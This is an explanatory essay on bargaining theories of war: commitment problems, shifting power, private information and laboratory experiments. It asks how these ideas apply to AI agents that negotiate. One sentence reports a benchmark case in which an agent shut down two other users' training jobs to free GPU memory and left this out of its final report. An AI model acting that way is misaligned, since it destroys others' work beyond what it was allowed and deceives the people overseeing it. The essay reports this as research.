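# Can AI agents solve the commitment problems that make rational actors fight?

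## Why rational actors should settle, and why they sometimes fight

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, often territory, and each can either accept a division of it or fight for the whole. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the two sides together end up with less than they had to share. The puzzle is why they don't agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would produce and avoid the losses. Legal scholars ask the same question about lawsuits that go to trial, and researchers have begun to ask it about AI systems that bargain with one another.

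The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the idea its standard form. Fearon set aside the familiar explanations that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens. He thought both mattered in practice, but argued that nobody can say how much they explain without first knowing when two rational sides, each acting as a single decision-maker, would fight.

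### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs A 10 and B 15. On average, A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Either side can fight without the other's consent, so neither will accept less than this in a settlement, which is a division both sides accept instead of fighting. Because the two amounts add up to only 75 of the 100 available, any settlement that gives A between 50 and 75 and B the rest is better for both than war. For example, a 60–40 split gives each side its average winnings from the war without the costs of fighting.

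The general case sets the prize at 1. Write p for the probability that A wins, and c_A and c_B for the two sides' costs. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share in a settlement, A prefers settling when x is more than p − c_A, and B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. So both prefer a settlement whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

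This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so the range exists as long as fighting costs anything. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range in the example would run from 70 to 95.

The result shows that some common explanations of war are inadequate. War can't be explained just by both sides expecting to gain more than they lose, because in the example both expect a net gain, of 50 and 25, and still have better options. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting explains why they can fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off.

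Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. First, the simple formula assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, so a sure 60 is worth as much to them as a 60 per cent chance of 100. Risk aversion only widens the bargaining range, but a strong enough taste for risk could eliminate it. Second, the prize must be divisible, so that some feasible split falls inside the range. Third, the calculation above assumes that both sides have the same estimate of p. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A holds out for 50 and B for 55, and no split of 100 satisfies both.

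Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If rational sides disagree, one must know something the other does not. Sides might also disagree because someone has trouble working through a complicated problem, which is plausible, but then the actors are not all fully rational.

### What can stop a settlement

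One of the two causes that Fearon accepts is private information combined with a motive to misreport it. Each side knows things about its own strength, costs and resolve that the other does not. Ignorance alone would not cause a war, since the two sides could share what they know and settle within the bargaining range. But a side that wants a larger share gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and a side that plans a surprise gains by looking weaker. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win. A side that has to make demands without knowing the other's strength or resolve may rationally run some risk of war for the sake of better terms.

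Talking does not remove the uncertainty about who would fight, because a claim of resolve is usually cheap talk, meaning a message that carries no penalty and binds nobody. If A eased its demand whenever B announced that it would fight, even a B that would back down would make the announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that in his model, provided A does not pick its demands at random, A demands the same whatever B says, and the chance of war is the same as if B could not speak. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon's proof does not cover costly signals, such as mobilising an army, or sides that meet often enough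 to care about their reputations.

The other cause is the commitment problem, which can arise even between sides that know everything about each other. Both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because at least one of them would gain by breaking it later and nothing prevents this. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead. They lack enforcement, which is anything that makes breaking an agreement impossible or unprofitable.

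Suppose the costs are still 10 and 15, but surprise helps the attacker, so A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. A can now get 80 − 10 = 70 by attacking first, and B can get 60 − 15 = 45. To leave neither side tempted to attack, a split would have to total at least 115, and there is only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to an open war at the old odds, but they cannot rely on it, because under any split at least one of them does better by attacking first. In general, this happens when the gain in A's chances from attacking first instead of second is larger than the two sides' combined costs. Fearon doubts that advantages that large are common. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

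He finds the same inability to promise in two other situations. In the first, a side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms, which may lead its rival to fight now. In the second, the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, so the side that gains it cannot promise not to use that strength to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

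Two sides often fail to settle even after learning about each other, which is hard to explain if private information is what keeps them apart. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell pointed to civil wars that drag on for years after the fighters have come to know each other well, and to Britain in 1939, which moved closer to war as it became more certain what Hitler wanted. Powell did not dismiss informational explanations, but he proposed studying games in which both sides know everything, so that any remaining fighting must have another cause. States meet that condition only in theory, but an experimenter can create it for two AI agents by writing their instructions.

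### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon allowed a third cause in principle, a prize that cannot be divided. If the prize of 100 is a throne that only one candidate can occupy, the only divisions are 100–0 and 0–100, and neither gives A between 50 and 75. He found this unconvincing as an account of real wars, because the winner can pay the loser or give way on another issue, and the two can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Where leaders do not try such arrangements, he suspected that the obstacle was usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

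Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause. If A and B draw lots for the throne, with a 0.6 chance for A, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 25. Both sides therefore do better with the draw than with war, even though the throne cannot be divided. But the loser of the draw gets nothing and could still expect 50 from war if it is A, or 25 if it is B, so it would fight unless something prevented it. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration is cheaper than going to court, but only helps if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The same argument covers sides that enjoy risk, since a lottery offers them the gamble without the destruction. He concludes that rationalist explanations of war come in two kinds, informational problems and commitment problems.

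Some writers still accept the third explanation, indivisibility. A paper on Russia's wars in Chechnya, in the journal *Security Studies*, attributes a "non-trivial proportion" of the violence since the Cold War to indivisible issues and to differences over time horizons. *Conflict*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Book, still lists indivisibility, along with power shifts and information problems, among the things that might make AI agents fight. Some of this disagreement may be about words. People may well bargain harder over holy places and homelands than over money, and Powell treats that as an open empirical question. His logic seems right, and it implies that anything that could enforce a lottery or a side-payment would also resolve disputes over things that nobody can divide.

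Two other explanations have a weaker claim to be on the list. Fearon suggested to Powell that fighting could be a coordination failure, in which two sides might fall into a worse pattern of mutual expectations when a peaceful one was equally available. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless someone can say why they would end up in the worse pattern. Powell himself added the cost of staying armed. If deterring an attack forever costs more than trying to remove the threat, a side may prefer to fight even when it is satisfied with the current division.

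### What counts as fighting among AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. An LLM agent is such a model when it chooses actions in an interaction, such as an offer, a command on a computer or a move in a game. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products in use, includes only systems that do most tasks independently, choose their own tools and can change things on a computer. Agents in bargaining experiments are often simpler, but the theory requires only that their choices decide the outcome. The person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates is its principal. The theory does not quite fit this arrangement, because Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker, and an agent may not pursue exactly what its principal wants.

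For such agents, as for states, fighting is any breakdown of bargaining that leaves both sides worse off than a deal they could have made. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, defines "conflict" more widely, as any outcome between parties with partly opposed aims that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. This includes wars and lawsuits, and also overfishing, where the parties may never have negotiated.

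In price bargaining, the range is easy to see. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) pairs a seller who will take no less than $225,000 with a buyer who will pay no more than $235,000. If they fail to agree, they lose $10,000 of joint gain, which is a mild form of fighting. Delay can also waste value, so *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, measures whether agents agree, how many rounds they take, and what share of the possible gain remains after the delay. Sometimes, though, walking away is the right choice. In one case in *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, the buyer insists on full freedom to use a site and the seller insists on preserving its current use. Their price limits overlap, but no deal satisfies both, so they should recognise this early and leave.

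AI agents may come to compete seriously for computing power. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents divide bandwidth and processor capacity on a mobile network, which is close to the divisible prize in textbook bargaining models. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents keep their remaining budgets and deadlines secret while bidding for time on a single shared machine, so a settlement is a schedule for its use. In *ClashBench* (2026), an agent that needed memory on a graphics processor shut down two training jobs belonging to other users without trying to bargain, finished its own task and left the shutdowns out of its final report. This counts as fighting if waiting or sharing would have been better for everyone than destroying the others' work.

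With three parties, it is harder to distinguish settling from fighting. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent worked out a schedule that would let it and a second agent use up all the cheap processor hours, leaving none for a third. This is a settlement between two agents at the third's expense, and the two-sided model does little to explain it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a line of studies in which LLM agents play nations in invented or historical crises. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, uses a much simpler game. In each period, every agent chooses between attacking and doing nothing, and a single attack ends the game and counts as war. In one version the agents can also exchange messages. These messages are cheap talk, since an agent may pledge restraint and attack anyway. The game has no prize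 to divide, so peace means mutual restraint rather than an agreed share. Chupilkin suggests adding private information and shifting power in later work.

In all these simulations, the experimenter sets the costs of fighting in the instructions or the scoring. An agent that ignores those costs has no reason to settle, so researchers could learn nothing from its attacks about private information or commitment problems.

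### Two different questions

When LLM agents fail to settle, the cause might be one of those above, or something the theory excludes, such as bad arithmetic or a habit picked up in training. Whether AI can supply commitments that people and states lack is a separate question, about enforcement rather than behaviour, and it would matter even if every agent bargained flawlessly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. In the hardest case, where adversaries are confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and use it, the paper finds that a credible promise might take technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work. A more skilful negotiator would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the situation itself.

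The answers can also differ from one another. An agent that blunders in open negotiation might do well under a contract that a court or a computer enforces, and an agent that bargains well might still have no way to bind its principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* offers some hope that AI systems could use new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency, but notes that many of the results so far are theoretical. It also points out that commitments can be used for coercion, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

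## How shifting power makes promises worthless, in theory and in the laboratory

A two-stage game captures Fearon's case of a rising side that cannot commit to today's terms. It is simple enough for students to play in a laboratory or, with some changes, for AI agents.

### A game with a foreseen shift in power

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used a version in which A and B have to divide a prize worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 2. In the first stage they are equally strong, so a war would give each side 5 of the prize, or 3 after costs. In the second stage A is stronger, so a war would give A 7 and B 3, or 5 and 1 after costs.

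A first proposes a division, and B either agrees or fights. If B agrees, A makes its final demand in the second stage, and B again agrees or fights. Neither side receives anything before the end, and only B can start a war. In the basic version, both sides know all of this, so neither has private information.

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. In the second stage B can get 1 by fighting, so it will accept an offer of 1, and A therefore demands 9. B can foresee this in the first stage, where it expects 1 if it waits and 3 if it fights at once, so it fights. Each side gets 3, and the war destroys 4 of the 10 they had to share.

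A's offer in the first stage makes no difference. A could promise to leave B 5, and both would then do better than in a war. But B knows that in the second stage, A could get 9 instead of 5 by reneging on this promise. War therefore happens in every subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game. This standard rules out empty threats and promises, including A's.

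Now suppose that something prevents A from changing its first demand. A asks for 7 and leaves B 3, which is as much as B could get by fighting at once, and B accepts. (This assumes that a side settles when settling and fighting are worth the same to it. If B fought in that case, A would have to leave it one point more.) B gets 3 with or without enforcement, but A gets 7 with it and 3 without it. The rising side therefore bears the whole loss from its own inability to commit, and it should welcome anything that binds it. A gets all the gain because it makes all the offers, and other bargaining rules might divide the gain between the two sides.

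A would also do better if it never became stronger. If a war in the second stage still gave each side 5 before costs, A would demand 7 and B would accept, just as with enforcement. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not always reduce its future power this way, and notes that states often abandon weapons programmes to avoid preventive wars. But a state may be able to restart its programme later, in which case giving it up is another promise that nobody enforces.

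### Three ways for power to shift

Commitment problems come in three main forms, and Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all of them.

A preventive attack means fighting now to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. In the two-stage game, B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears an attack, since A cannot start a war. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) gives the example of German strategists before the First World War, who considered attacking Russia because they expected it to grow stronger.

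A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against a rival that seems likely to attack soon. The philosopher Michael Walzer regards some such attacks as self-defence. Abbink and colleagues point out that this justification does not extend to preventive war, because a rival's growing ability to attack does not show that it intends to.

Pre-emption also involves a shift in power, even though neither side's army is growing. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in setting out Powell's reasoning, a side that holds back lets the advantage of surprise pass to its opponent. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, A's chance of winning halves if it lets B strike first. This kind of shift has a different remedy from others, though. Chadefaux mentions demilitarised zones, which make a surprise attack harder to launch but would do little for a country that fears its rival's economic growth.

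In the third form, as in Stalin's dispute with Finland, the thing at stake is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Here B can prevent the shift in power by refusing the concession, whereas in the preventive case power shifts simply because time passes. But refusing may lead to war with a dissatisfied A. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down for the same reason as in a preventive war, even though the sides' own choices now cause the shift.

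### How large the shift has to be

In the two-stage game, even a small decline in B's power would make B fight, because nothing is transferred until the end, when A will leave B only what B could then get by fighting. Most real rivals can avoid war by transferring something today, such as money or land, and Powell worked out when such transfers are not enough.

Suppose A and B have 10 to divide this year and another 10 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both amounts, while a war next year would decide only the second. Either war would cost each side 2. A would win a war next year with probability 0.7, so that war would be worth 5 to A and 1 to B.

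If the sides are evenly matched this year, B can expect 20 × 0.5 − 2 = 8 from fighting now. A can give B all of this year's 10, so B has no reason to fight, even if it expects little next year. (Even 7 would be enough, since B can count on at least 1 more next year.) The power shift is the same as in Quek's game, but here the sides can settle because A can pay in advance.

If instead B would win this year with probability 0.9, fighting now is worth 20 × 0.9 − 2 = 16 to B and 0 to A. A can hand over all of this year's 10, but B can count on at most 5 of next year's 10, because A will be able to get 5 by fighting. B can therefore expect no more than 15 from a deal, so it fights. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 17 and A 3, but that deal depends on a promise A would later gain by breaking.

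Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gave a general version of this condition. Write V for everything the two sides have to divide, now and later, and W for what a side can get by fighting. Leaving aside that people may value future gains less than present ones, bargaining is sure to break down when

W_A(later) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)].

The left side is A's gain from the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two parties would save by not fighting now. In the example, A's gain is 5 − 0 = 5 and the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4.

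The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the condition compares one period with the next. Powell also considers two patient sides that divide something in every period, indefinitely. If war would destroy a fraction d of its value, the declining side, B, fights when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d) from one period to the next. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, that threshold is 25 percentage points. A single rise of 30 points would lead to war, but three rises of 10 points in separate periods would not, because A could compensate B a little at a time.

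Anything that lets A pay more today makes settlement easier. Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A recession can make settlement harder. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor control the government and would like to buy off a rich elite that could overthrow them. A coup costs less during a recession, so even cutting taxes to zero may not satisfy the rich. The poor could promise to keep taxes low in later years too, but the rich seize power during the recession because they know that once it ends, the threat of a coup will pass and the poor will no longer have a reason to keep the promise.

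Powell acknowledges that shifts this large may seem implausible, because a side losing power could often offset part of the change by moving money from civilian spending to its army. The strongest statistical evidence he found comes from American state politics, where losing a few seats can cost a party its majority. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats who expected to lose control soon were more likely to pass laws that made policies hard to change. It is less clear what would cause such sudden shifts in countries with weak institutions, where civil wars are more common, but a change of foreign allies is one possibility. Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 civil wars chosen at random from 139 and found that changes in foreign support for one side tended to coincide with the end of the war. Powell leaves open how many real conflicts this mechanism explains.

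### Quek's test of enforcement

History alone is unlikely to settle the matter. The economist Abbink observes in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that no two wars differ in only one respect, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single factor. In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule of a game and keep the others the same.

The political scientist Dustin Tingley published an early experiment of this kind in 2011. People played a bargaining game that had a 0.3 probability of continuing for another round in one condition and 0.7 in the other. They started more preventive wars when the game was more likely to continue. The theory predicts this, because a longer future increases what the declining side will lose by waiting but not what the rising side can offer today. But as Quek (2013) pointed out in *Rationalist Causes of War*, both conditions contained a commitment problem, so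 Tingley had varied the size of the problem without removing it.

Quek removed it in half of the conditions by having a computer enforce A's first demand. One group of players knew the opponent's cost of war and another did not, which made the experiment a 2×2 design. The players took the roles of national leaders in the two-stage game. They changed opponents after every round and never met the same one twice under the same rules, so they had little chance to build a reputation. They earned 50 cents for each point in nine rounds that the computer picked at random from the session.

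The theory predicts war in every game without enforcement, and no war with enforcement when costs are public. Quek found that war was much more common without enforcement. Each player played five rounds under one rule and then five under the other, so the difference cannot be due to one group containing more aggressive people.

B had good reason to distrust an offer that A could change, because A stood to earn real money by reneging and would never meet that opponent again under the same rules. The instructions may also have encouraged hard bargaining. According to the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, each player was told that as a leader "you will want to get the BEST DEAL for your country".

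Quek then ran five rounds in which B could declare war without waiting to see A's demand, so the two sides could in effect move at the same time. Everyone now knew that war cost each side 2. The lack of enforcement made war more common in these rounds too.

Losing a few dollars is not much like fighting a war, but Quek replies that the theory concerns the pattern of incentives rather than the size of the stakes. The low stakes could still bias the results in either direction. The experiment may understate the effect if people are less trusting when lives depend on a promise, or overstate it because a deadlier war gives people a stronger reason to avoid fighting.

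Quek also examined Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941. The United States had cut off oil to Japan, which depended on imports and could expect to grow much weaker. Using records of policy discussions from before and after the embargo, Quek argues that Japan's leaders quickly moved to an active pro-war position once they faced this decline. The timing fits the theory, but one case can't show that the expected decline caused the decision, especially since an embargo can also provoke anger.

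### Why hidden costs made no difference

In Quek's experiment, the overall rate of war was almost the same whether or not the two sides knew each other's costs. This result does not show that private information rarely causes fighting.

Quek hid only the costs of war. Both sides knew how strong each would be in each stage. They could not send messages, so B could not exaggerate its resolve, whereas Fearon's explanation combines private information with a motive to misreport it. The instructions said that the computer would assign each player a cost between 0 and 4, but every player's cost was 2.

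This last feature matters a great deal because it can make A risk war even when there is enforcement. Suppose A thinks that B's cost is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A demand of 5 is safe and earns A 5. If A demands 7, B will fight if its cost is 0 or 1, since fighting would get it 5 or 4, and will accept otherwise. A gets 3 from fighting, so it expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4. A demand of 6 is also worth 5.4, and 8 is worth only 5. So A should demand 6 or 7 and accept some risk of war.

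But the experiment included no Bs who would have fought over these demands. Each B had a cost of 2 and could get 3 by fighting, so it had no reason to refuse the 3 or 4 that A would leave it. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* predicts a positive risk of war in this condition, which is correct for the range of opponents A had to consider but not for the ones it actually met.

In theory, without enforcement, B should fight whether or not A knows B's costs, so private information should cause no additional wars. The experiment therefore gave private information very little chance to make a difference. Quek limits the finding to bargaining "in the shadow of shifting power", but even that is a little broad, because everyone in the test had the same costs.

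### When the rising side can pay in advance

Abbink and colleagues tested a game closer to the one Powell had in mind, in which the rising side can give something away before power shifts. In their experiment, 470 students in Nanjing each played 20 rounds. Each round has two stages, and in each stage the rising side offers the declining side a share of 10 tokens, which the declining side accepts or fights. A war in either stage costs each side 5 tokens, cancels any earlier payment, and gives the winner all 20 tokens. In the basic version, the declining side wins a war with probability 0.8 in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second. Again, only the declining side can start a war, so it cannot be fighting out of fear of an attack.

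The rising side can hand over at most 10 in the first stage. The declining side will then accept an offer of zero in the second stage, because a war would be worth only 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 to it and would cancel the 10 it already has. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 to the declining side, while fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11, so it should fight.

More generally, let each stage's tokens count as 1, and write P for the declining side's first-stage chance of winning and C for the cost of war. War is unavoidable when

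2P − C > 1.

The left side of the inequality is what the declining player expects from fighting immediately for both stages' tokens, and the right side is the most the rising player can pay it immediately. In the basic version, the left side is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, just over the limit.

Each of the other six versions changed one thing. The last column gives the share of rounds in which the declining side fought in the first stage.

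| Version | Change from the basic game | Theory predicts | First-stage wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Declining side first wins with probability 0.7, not 0.8 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Commitment | Rising side's plan for the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Chat | Two minutes of free messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Repeated play | Same opponent and same roles for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
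| High cost | War costs each side 9, not 5 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Low cost | War costs each side 1, not 5 | War | 71.8% |

A smaller shift in power reduced the number of wars, as the theory predicts, and the responses to particular offers also fit the theory. When the rising side offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, the declining side fought 46.8 per cent of the time in the basic version, but only 25.1 per cent of the time with the smaller shift. When the rising side offered fewer than 9, which is too little in either version, the difference in how often the declining side fought was not statistically significant.

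The cost of war had a much larger effect. When the rising side offered all 10 tokens, the declining side still fought 65.2 per cent of the time if war was cheap, but only 7.8 per cent if it was expensive, and in the expensive case preventive wars almost disappeared in later rounds. Abbink and colleagues note the uncomfortable implication that more destructive weapons could make preventive war less likely.

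The basic version and the one with the smaller shift are only two tokens apart. In the basic version, a declining side that accepts 10 instead of fighting gives up one token on average and avoids a gamble that could leave it with a loss, so many people would reasonably take the 10. Quek's game gives B a much clearer reason to fight, because a B that trusts A can expect to lose two-thirds of what it could have had, and the payoff from war is certain.

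### Why binding promises helped so little

In the commitment version, the rising side announced its second-stage offer in advance and the computer carried it out. This should have prevented every war, because the rising side only had to offer 11 tokens in total, keeping 9 for itself instead of an expected loss of 1. But the rate of war fell by only about 12 percentage points, from 56.6 to 44.3 per cent.

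One reason is that many offers were too low, and enforcement only ensures that offers are kept. In 42.2 per cent of cases the rising side offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and the declining side then fought 59.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps some players thought an even split of 10 each was fair, though it gave the declining side slightly less than it could expect from a war.

Low offers explain only part of the fighting. Even when the total was at least 11 tokens, the declining side fought 31.8 per cent of the time. At exactly 11, peace and war are worth the same on average, so a player who enjoyed a gamble might choose war. Others may have thought that their strong position entitled them to more, but the experiment does not separate these motives.

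Commitment also benefited the declining side, when in theory the rising side should have received all the gains. The declining side's average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while the rising side's barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6. Once able to commit, some rising sides offered more than they needed to, and others still offered too little and had to fight.

More surprisingly, non-binding chat seems to have worked better than a binding promise. War was less common in the chat version, at 28.9 per cent, than in the commitment version. Conversation helped in a way that merely stating intentions did not. In all versions without binding plans, the rising side also announced what it meant to offer in the second stage, and those announcements had no detectable effect.

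The conversations seem to have helped the players agree on an equal division. They could do this by giving the declining side 10 tokens at once and nothing later, which required no trust, or 5 in each stage, which required the declining side to trust that the second 5 would come. In the basic version, the declining side rejected about two-thirds of first offers of 5, but with chat it rejected only 31.2 per cent of them. This suggests that talking made some players more willing to rely on a later payment that the rising side could have kept.

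Repeated play with the same opponent also reduced war. In Nanjing, the same two people restarted the whole contest each round with their original strengths restored, so a player who behaved badly could suffer for it in the next round. This need not contradict Tingley's finding that a longer future made war more common, because in that experiment a longer future raised the stakes of a single contest for power. Great powers usually can't start again after a preventive war, but firms that negotiate every year may be closer to the position of the Nanjing players.

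In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) registered a follow-up experiment in which trade enlarges the amount to be shared but also speeds up the shift in power. The declining side can use sanctions to slow that shift. Dong and Huang expect war to be most likely at a medium level of trade, where power shifts quickly but sanctions are still weak.

### Promises that people keep anyway

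Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether an agreement has to be binding. Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta (2013) let people make side-payments to avoid a costly contest. According to Abbink and colleagues, the payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. But in a later experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and colleagues, two sides could settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and many losers accepted the result even though they were free to fight. Powell thought this kind of lottery would fail without enforcement.

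Losers were especially likely to accept the coin toss's result in groups that had chosen the toss and paid for it. This may be because paying made people feel more committed, or because those who never meant to accept a loss did not pay. But charging for the coin toss led to more conflict overall than offering it free or imposing it.

People's stated attitudes are also more cooperative than the theory assumes. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked people how the United States should act in imagined disputes. When the United States was losing power, larger shifts increased support for force, partly because people doubted the other country would keep its word. Earlier public commitments to the existing division of territory weakened this effect, even though nothing enforced them. When the United States was gaining power, most people did not want it to take advantage of the shift.

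But these respondents were giving advice about an imaginary crisis and lost nothing by being generous, while the students in Nanjing had money at stake. Abbink and colleagues found that in the basic version of their game, rising sides offered an average of only about half a token out of 10 once they had become stronger, although many had handed over all 10 tokens in the first stage. Some people evidently keep promises they would gain by breaking, but a declining side has to decide whether to fight before it knows if it is dealing with one of them.

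## Private information: bargaining without knowing what the other side will accept

Even when every promise is binding, two sides can fail to settle because one asks for more than the other will give. In Nanjing, many rising sides asked for too much although they knew exactly what the declining side could get by fighting, so they were probably making a mistake. But asking for too much can be rational when a side does not know what the other will accept.

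### The trade-off between risk and return

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10. War is therefore worth 50 to A. B's cost is now either 5 or 25. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts or fights. Power does not shift and any agreement is binding, so there is no commitment problem.

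If B's cost is 5, it can get 40 − 5 = 35 by fighting. If its cost is 25, it can get only 15. A demand of 65 leaves B with 35, so B always accepts. A demand of 85 leaves B with 15, so B accepts if its cost is high and fights if its cost is low. A then expects

0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5,

which is more than the safe 65. A therefore demands 85 and accepts an even chance of war.

Neither side has miscalculated. If A knew B's costs, it would demand 65 from a low-cost B and 85 from a high-cost one, there would never be a war, and A would get 75 on average. That is 7.5 more than it averages without knowing, which is half of the 15 that a war with a low-cost B destroys.

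A prefers the safe demand if it thinks the chance that B has a high cost of war is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. It also prefers the safe demand if its own cost of war rises from 10 to 20, because the risky demand is then worth only 62.5. An experiment can observe the wars that risky demands cause only if some of its Bs would fight, and none of the Bs in Quek's experiment would.

A's demand also has to be final. If A would lower its demand to 65 after a refusal, a high-cost B would refuse too and wait for the better offer. Real bargainers can usually make another offer, so private information often leads to delay instead of a complete breakdown. Waiting hurts some sides more than others, and a side that holds out for a long time shows that it can tolerate the delay.

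### Why talking does not help

B could tell A its cost, but this would be cheap talk, and A should ignore it because a high-cost B could gain 20 by claiming a cost of 5. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the general theory in 1982. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. A's and B's interests are not sufficiently aligned in this example.

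People in experiments tend to reveal more than this theory predicts, and their listeners sometimes trust them too much. Lorè and colleagues consider it an open question whether LLMs share these habits.

### What Myerson and Satterthwaite proved

Different rules could prevent the war in the example. If the only choice were between fighting and a 60–40 split, both sides would choose the split whatever B's cost. The war happens because A can choose its demand and gains on average by asking for more.

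In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining between a seller who privately knows its cost and a buyer who privately knows what the item is worth to it. The possible costs and values overlap, so neither side can be sure that any price would suit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can make the two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller if honesty must be each side's best policy, neither side can expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

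The difficulty is giving both sides a reason to be honest. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the price depends on what they report, the buyer will understate its value and the seller will overstate its cost. A mediator could remove both motives by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value. With a cost of 50 and a value of 70, the buyer would pay 50 and the seller would receive 70, but somebody else would have to supply the remaining 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every other way of guaranteeing all the worthwhile trades also runs a deficit on average.

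Without outside money, the best possible procedure in this example allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. It achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains but only 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades. A simple procedure can match this result. Each side secretly names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 70 offers 55 and a seller with a cost of 50 asks for about 58, so they miss a trade that would have helped both.

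The theorem does not apply directly to war, because when war is costly, some settlement is always better for both sides than fighting. If only the costs are private, both sides would accept a division of the prize that matches their odds of winning. But private information about strength can make war unavoidable in a similar way.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own side knows which. A strong army always beats a weak one, and equally matched armies each have a 50% chance of winning. A strong side therefore wins with probability 0.75 on average, so it expects 65 from war and will not settle for less. If the two sides always settled, a weak side could claim to be strong and get just as much, since it would never have to fight. Each side would then have to receive at least 65 on average,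 for a total of 130. Since there is only 100 to divide, no procedure that both sides are free to leave can guarantee peace here.

### When everyone has a reason to reveal the truth

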